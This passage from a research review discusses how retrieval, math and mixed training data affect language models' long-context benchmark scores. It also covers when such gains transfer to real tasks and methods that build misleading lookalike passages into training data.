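Retrieval training raised five of the seven scores but lowered AA-LCR and GraphWalks by about three points each, while math training raised all seven. Part of the improvement seems to have little to do with the type of data, since scores on one benchmark, a set of questions about financial documents, rose by 8 to 10 points with every mix. That benchmark accounts for about half of the average gain from retrieval training.

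Xu and colleagues conclude that the three types complement one another, which is plausible but not well established. The full mix is only 0.7 points ahead of math alone. Differences of about a point may be chance, since training on evidence and math together averaged 56.0, lower than training on either alone.

### When the gains carry over

Transfer seems most likely when the model is still weak at retrieval. Xiong and colleagues' 350 dictionary prompts helped a Mistral model that tended to miss answers late in a 4K-token input, while ProLong gained nothing from synthetic data after billions of tokens of long-context training. This fits Gao and colleagues' first explanation. LongMagpie is a partial exception, since its base model also had extensive long-context training, but its lead over the best short dataset on HELMET was too small to count much against the explanation.

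For training to help, the real task also has to resemble the training task in more than length. In An and colleagues' study, performance improved most on questions whose answers lie in a few passages, the kind used in training. Training on retrieval alone made Qwen3-4B worse at following links.

Lookalike passages are the most important practical gap, because real documents are full of them. Two recent projects build them into the training data. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) has a stronger model write passages that share names and relationships with the correct chain of facts but lead to a wrong conclusion, and discards any that contain the right answer. *LongTraceRL* (2026) collects its distractors from the behavior of a search agent looking for the answer. Both methods target the weakness Xiong and colleagues found in their dictionary training. A developer would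 need a test with equally misleading passages to find out whether they work, since a model could pass a plain needle test without having learned to reject such passages.
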